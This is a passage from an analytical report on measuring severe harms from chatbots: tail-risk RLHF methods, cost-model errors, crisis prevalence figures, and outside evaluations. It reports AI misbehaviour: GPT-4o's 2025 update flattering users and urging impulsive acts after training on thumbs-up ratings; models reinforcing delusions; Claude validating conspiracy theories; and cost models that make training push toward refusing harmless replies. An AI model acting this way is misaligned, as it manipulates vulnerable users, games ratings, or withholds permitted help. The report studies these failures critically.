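Most of the improvement over the reference model comes from adding a cost constraint at all. Safe RLHF raises the share of safe replies from 55% to 93%, and the best version of RAD raises it to 97%. The second gain is smaller but still matters, because it cuts unsafe replies by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

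The improvement seems to come from extra weight on the tail. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. A version based on value at risk did worse on BeaverTails, at 88%, and its results varied a lot between runs. On HarmBench, the power and exponential weights had the clearest advantage over Safe RLHF. The CVaR version puts the most weight on the tail, but its lead of under four points was smaller than the variation between runs.

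The CVaR version also had a lower CVaR of cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, which is the trade-off that theory predicts. It lost more often on helpfulness, as did the linear and value-at-risk versions. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable in medicine or law. The reward model used in training also judged helpfulness, so it is unclear how much users would notice the difference.

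The tests are weaker evidence about severe harm than about the share of unsafe replies. On BeaverTails, the cost model that guided the training also scored the results, so the test can't reveal that model's mistakes. HarmBench had an independent judge, but a reply that was slightly less harmful counted as much as one that avoided a disaster. When 7% of replies are unsafe, the worst 10% is mostly fairly ordinary failures. A harm that appeared in one reply in 10,000 would make up a thousandth of that tail.

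### Finding the severe cases during training

A narrower tail would concentrate on rarer replies, but it would also depend more on the cost model's scores. Pandit and colleagues found faults in the cost model from Safe RLHF, one of which comes from training on comparisons. When people compare two harmless replies, the model has to give the slightly less safe one a higher cost. For k replies to the same prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless reply's cost above zero; five replies are enough in their example.

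The cost model also reacts to alarming words. A novelist asked how a character could pick a lock and was told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. People labelled the reply safe, but the cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues instead trained a cost model on safe and unsafe labels alone. It gave the locksmith reply 0.05 and agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. But its score estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe, not how much harm the reply would do. An obvious but minor violation could score 0.99, while a disguised instruction that gets someone killed could score 0.6. A tail built from these scores would contain the most obvious violations, which may not be the most severe.

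Tail objectives magnify the cost model's errors. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that CVaR can multiply a single case's weight by up to one over the tail share, or 10,000 for the worst 0.01%. If the cost model wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 as disastrous, those false alarms would fill the worst 0.01%, and training would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless replies.

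Severe replies also have to appear during training, because weighting can't affect replies that aren't sampled. If a model gives one severe reply in every 10,000 and each training step uses 512 replies, about 95% of steps will contain no severe replies. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model to produce low-reward replies more often, so that the main model gets more training in avoiding them. This resembles the importance sampling that testers use to estimate rare risks, and it also depends on a score that can distinguish bad replies from others.

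RAD also ranks replies rather than people, so it can miss harm that builds up over many replies, as tests of single replies can. Unless the conversation it scores shows that the user is recovering from alcoholism, a cost model can't detect that advice to relax and have a drink is dangerous for them.

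## Severe harms in deployed chatbots and the figures used to report them

Companies that run chatbots can search real conversations for signs of a crisis, which outside testers usually can't do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often these signs appear in ChatGPT, both as a share of the people who use it in a given week and as a share of messages. The table shows these estimates. Its last column converts the user shares to numbers of people, using the count of 800 million weekly users in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

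| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows don't add up to a total.

The share of messages with signs of possible psychosis or mania is one-seventh the share of users who show them. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains a sign, or one in 35 if they send five times as many. In the suicide row, the user share is only three times the message share, but it covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The gap would be wider if both shares counted the same signs.

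The weekly share also doesn't determine the share over a year. If the same 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it could approach 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%.

### Distress is not the same as harm

These figures describe the state people were in, not whether ChatGPT harmed them. Many of the 560,000 were probably ill before they opened the chatbot, and some may have got useful help from it. A developer comparing two versions needs to know how each version changes people's state.

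People who were already in distress could also fill the tail that CVaR averages, as 10,000 unaffected users did in the running example. If the tail is the worst-off 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, it holds 800,000 people, fewer than the 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Ranking users by their losses instead requires knowing how they would have fared without the chatbot.

The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag about 0.16% of all users, and most of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't give the detector's error rates.

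### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

The same publication reports how well the model responds. OpenAI built three tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations selected because models were likely to handle them badly. An automated evaluator measured how often the model complied with the company's guidelines. OpenAI separately estimated how much non-compliance had fallen in real traffic.

| Topic | Previous GPT-5, hard test | Updated GPT-5, hard test | Fall in non-compliance, real traffic |
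|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

OpenAI warns, as it does for its main safety tests, that the error rates do not represent average traffic, but the warning is easy to miss. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time, apparently using the failure rate from the hard test on suicide. The data give no basis for multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week.

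The tests don't reliably predict relative improvement either. On the psychosis test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated reduction of 65% in real traffic. On the suicide test, the reduction was 61%, much closer to the estimate for real traffic.

The most useful number, how often the model still responds badly to people in a crisis, is missing. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply, the first would leave 42,000 bad replies a week and the second 420. The risk also adds up over long conversations. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being bad, someone who gets 20 replies has an 18% chance of getting at least one bad one.

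In a separate check, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. But they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each marked 80% of replies as desirable at random would agree on 68% by chance. Small differences between models on such a measure therefore mean little, even with thousands of replies.

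OpenAI also chose which figures to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are on top of mental health problems. His warning is a reason to want outside tests, but OpenAI's figures are still useful because they showed more people in distress than anyone outside the company could have counted.

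### Fourteen rates instead of one score

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an outside test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

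To make the invented users realistic, Transluce used data from companies whose models it was testing. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so those results may differ from what people saw in the apps. For the models it tested both ways, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

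Transluce reports a rate for each behaviour and model instead of averaging the 14 rates into one score. An average could hide a high rate of one behaviour. A model that reinforced delusions in 36% of conversations but never showed the other 13 behaviours would average 2.6%, the same as a model that showed each behaviour in 2.6% of conversations. Averaging also requires deciding how much each behaviour counts, and equal weights would count a failure to suggest a helpline as much as an endorsement of suicide.

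Separate rates matter even more because good and bad behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. Axios reports that a model may urge a user to seek support while also supplying what the user asked for, such as fiction about suicide or help with preparing for death. If a score added a point for suggesting a helpline and subtracted one for writing a farewell note, it would rate the reply as neutral.

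Even 14 separate rates don't show how the failures are spread across people. If two harmful behaviours each occur in 10% of conversations, they might affect the same 10% or two separate groups that make up 20%. Transluce has released the transcripts and more than a million judgments, so other researchers could work this out and compute a tail score for each model. That score would describe the invented users, many of whom Transluce designed as difficult edge cases, so it wouldn't measure the share of real users at risk. Each variant averaged about 650 conversations, so a behaviour that never appeared could still occur in up to about one such conversation in 200.

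OpenAI has since widened its testing beyond emergencies, which were the focus of most earlier evaluations according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The new benchmark uses realistic mental health conversations and was developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Broader coverage makes the choice of aggregation rule more important. If emergencies made up 5% of a test scored by plain pass rate, a model could fail all of them and still get 95%.

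### Figures and ratings for teenagers

In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break.

The second figure adds a lot to the first, because an average of 15 minutes could mean that every teenager spends 15 minutes, or that one in 12 spends three hours and the others spend none. But time is only a rough proxy for harm, since three hours of homework count the same as three hours of talking to a chatbot instead of friends. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway.

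On the same day, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, gave ChatGPT's teen mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable". The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product Unacceptable on two principles, High on four and Moderate on two. If we number the five grades from 1 (Minimal) to 5 (Unacceptable), the eight ratings average exactly 4, or High. The overall rating is therefore worse than the average and equal to the worst of the eight.

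That fits maximin applied to principles, but it also fits other rules. For instance, the Youth AI Safety Institute may give special weight to keeping children safe, which is one of the two principles rated Unacceptable. Its *AI Mental Health Apps* assessment rates the app Wysa as Unacceptable, but this doesn't show which rule the Institute uses. The ratings by principle that seem to be Wysa's include several at Unacceptable and two at High, so their average would also be close to the worst grade.

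The Institute treats five severe harms as "Red Lines" and requires a score of at least 95% on each. ChatGPT missed the threshold on three. Separate thresholds are stricter than a single threshold on the average. A product that scored 100% on two harms and 94% on three would pass with an average of 96.4%, but it would miss three of the five separate thresholds. However, each separate threshold is still a pass rate, so it allows one failure in 20 no matter how severe that failure is.

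The most striking result was that no parent received an alert when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. A small sample is enough here because the apparent failure is common. If alerts worked on even 22% of such accounts, the chance of seeing none in 12 would be about 5%. Geo News quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Testing more accounts wouldn't resolve that dispute unless the testers also recorded when the controls became active.

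### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o shows how averages can affect a release decision. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had recognized the problem by Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users.

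OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on the company's standard test sets and in A/B tests before release. In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company compared aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model because users had rated it well, and later called this the wrong decision.

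OpenAI had also added a reward based on the thumbs-up ratings to the model's training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI could see the problem only when the changes were combined, as with separately tested features that together harm too many users.

As in the experiment with simulated feedback, giving more weight to the worst ratings probably wouldn't have helped, because the people at risk may rate the chatbot highly. The expert testers had better information because they judged the behaviour itself rather than how much people liked it.

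OpenAI promised to block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. That gives such concerns something like absolute priority over user ratings. The promise's practical effect depends largely on how serious a concern must be to block a release. OpenAI set no threshold, and some tester will have a doubt about almost any release.

The episode is weaker evidence about accepting a disaster for a few people in exchange for small gains for many. OpenAI's account doesn't report whether the update seriously harmed anyone or, if so, how many people. It does establish that a company with several kinds of evidence based its decision on the averaged ratings, and that those ratings were misleading.

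### Conversations that users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in another company's chatbot. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential" as none, mild, moderate or severe, based on whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their own moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

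| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 270 |

These categories come closer to harm than OpenAI's do. Like OpenAI's figures, the first row describes the user's condition, but the second describes what the chatbot did, and the last two concern effects on the user. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

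Sharma and colleagues regard the last two rates as likely lower bounds, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The severe category is also broad, and includes both confirming a delusion about a government plot and providing fabricated information, which can be far less serious. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but by that measure a conversation that the classifier rated severe and a person rated moderate would count as a match. Because severe ratings are so rare, such disagreements could cause a large error in their rate.

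Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends on what people use the chatbot for. Suppose 10% of conversations are personal, with a rate of 5%, and the other 90% are technical, with a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.95%. If technical use doubles and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to about 0.74%, even though the affected users are no better off.

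Among conversations for which users submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so training on these ratings could encourage disempowering replies. In a separate test on synthetic prompts, a model that Anthropic trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Users who submit feedback may not be typical, and some may want to defer to the chatbot. But the result supports the concern from the GPT-4o case with data from a different company and a much larger set of conversations.

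Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This figure can't be converted to a number of people, because privacy restrictions limited the analysis to single transcripts. The conversations might involve 76,000 people who each had one, or far fewer people who returned several times a day. The rules for combining harms would treat those cases very differently.

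### What prevalence leaves out

Even a perfect count of people in distress wouldn't show whether the chatbot caused their distress. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. A court can examine the cause of one death in detail, but a single case can't show how often such harm occurs.

A company could use the A/B tests it already runs to measure average effects on large groups. It would randomly assign users to versions and compare later signs of crisis instead of thumbs-up ratings. If 1,500 users in a million show signs of suicidal planning under version A, and the 100 people harmed by version B raise that to 1,600, the developer needs about 2.4 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer in the running example has only a million users. OpenAI has more than enough,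 so sample size is not the obstacle for the largest companies.

Counts of signs also give little information about severity. A person with a passing thought of suicide may add as much to a message count as a person who is close to suicide. Someone can get much worse without any message that a classifier would flag, and Morrin and colleagues give compulsive use and loss of sleep as examples. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that, in a simulation study of nine models, concerning behaviour often built up over a conversation rather than coming from one reply. Counting flagged users instead of flagged messages wouldn't help if the flags depend on single messages.

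The people who fare worst may also disappear from the data. OpenAI's shares cover users active in a given week, so someone who stops using ChatGPT after a breakdown, or who dies, drops out of both the count and the total. Suppose 1,000 people enter a crisis every week. A weekly count would include about 10,000 of them if each kept using the chatbot for ten weeks, but only 1,000 if each left after one. An update that made crises worse, so that people left sooner, could then appear to make the product safer. To avoid this, a company would have to choose a group of users in advance and follow all of them, including those who leave.
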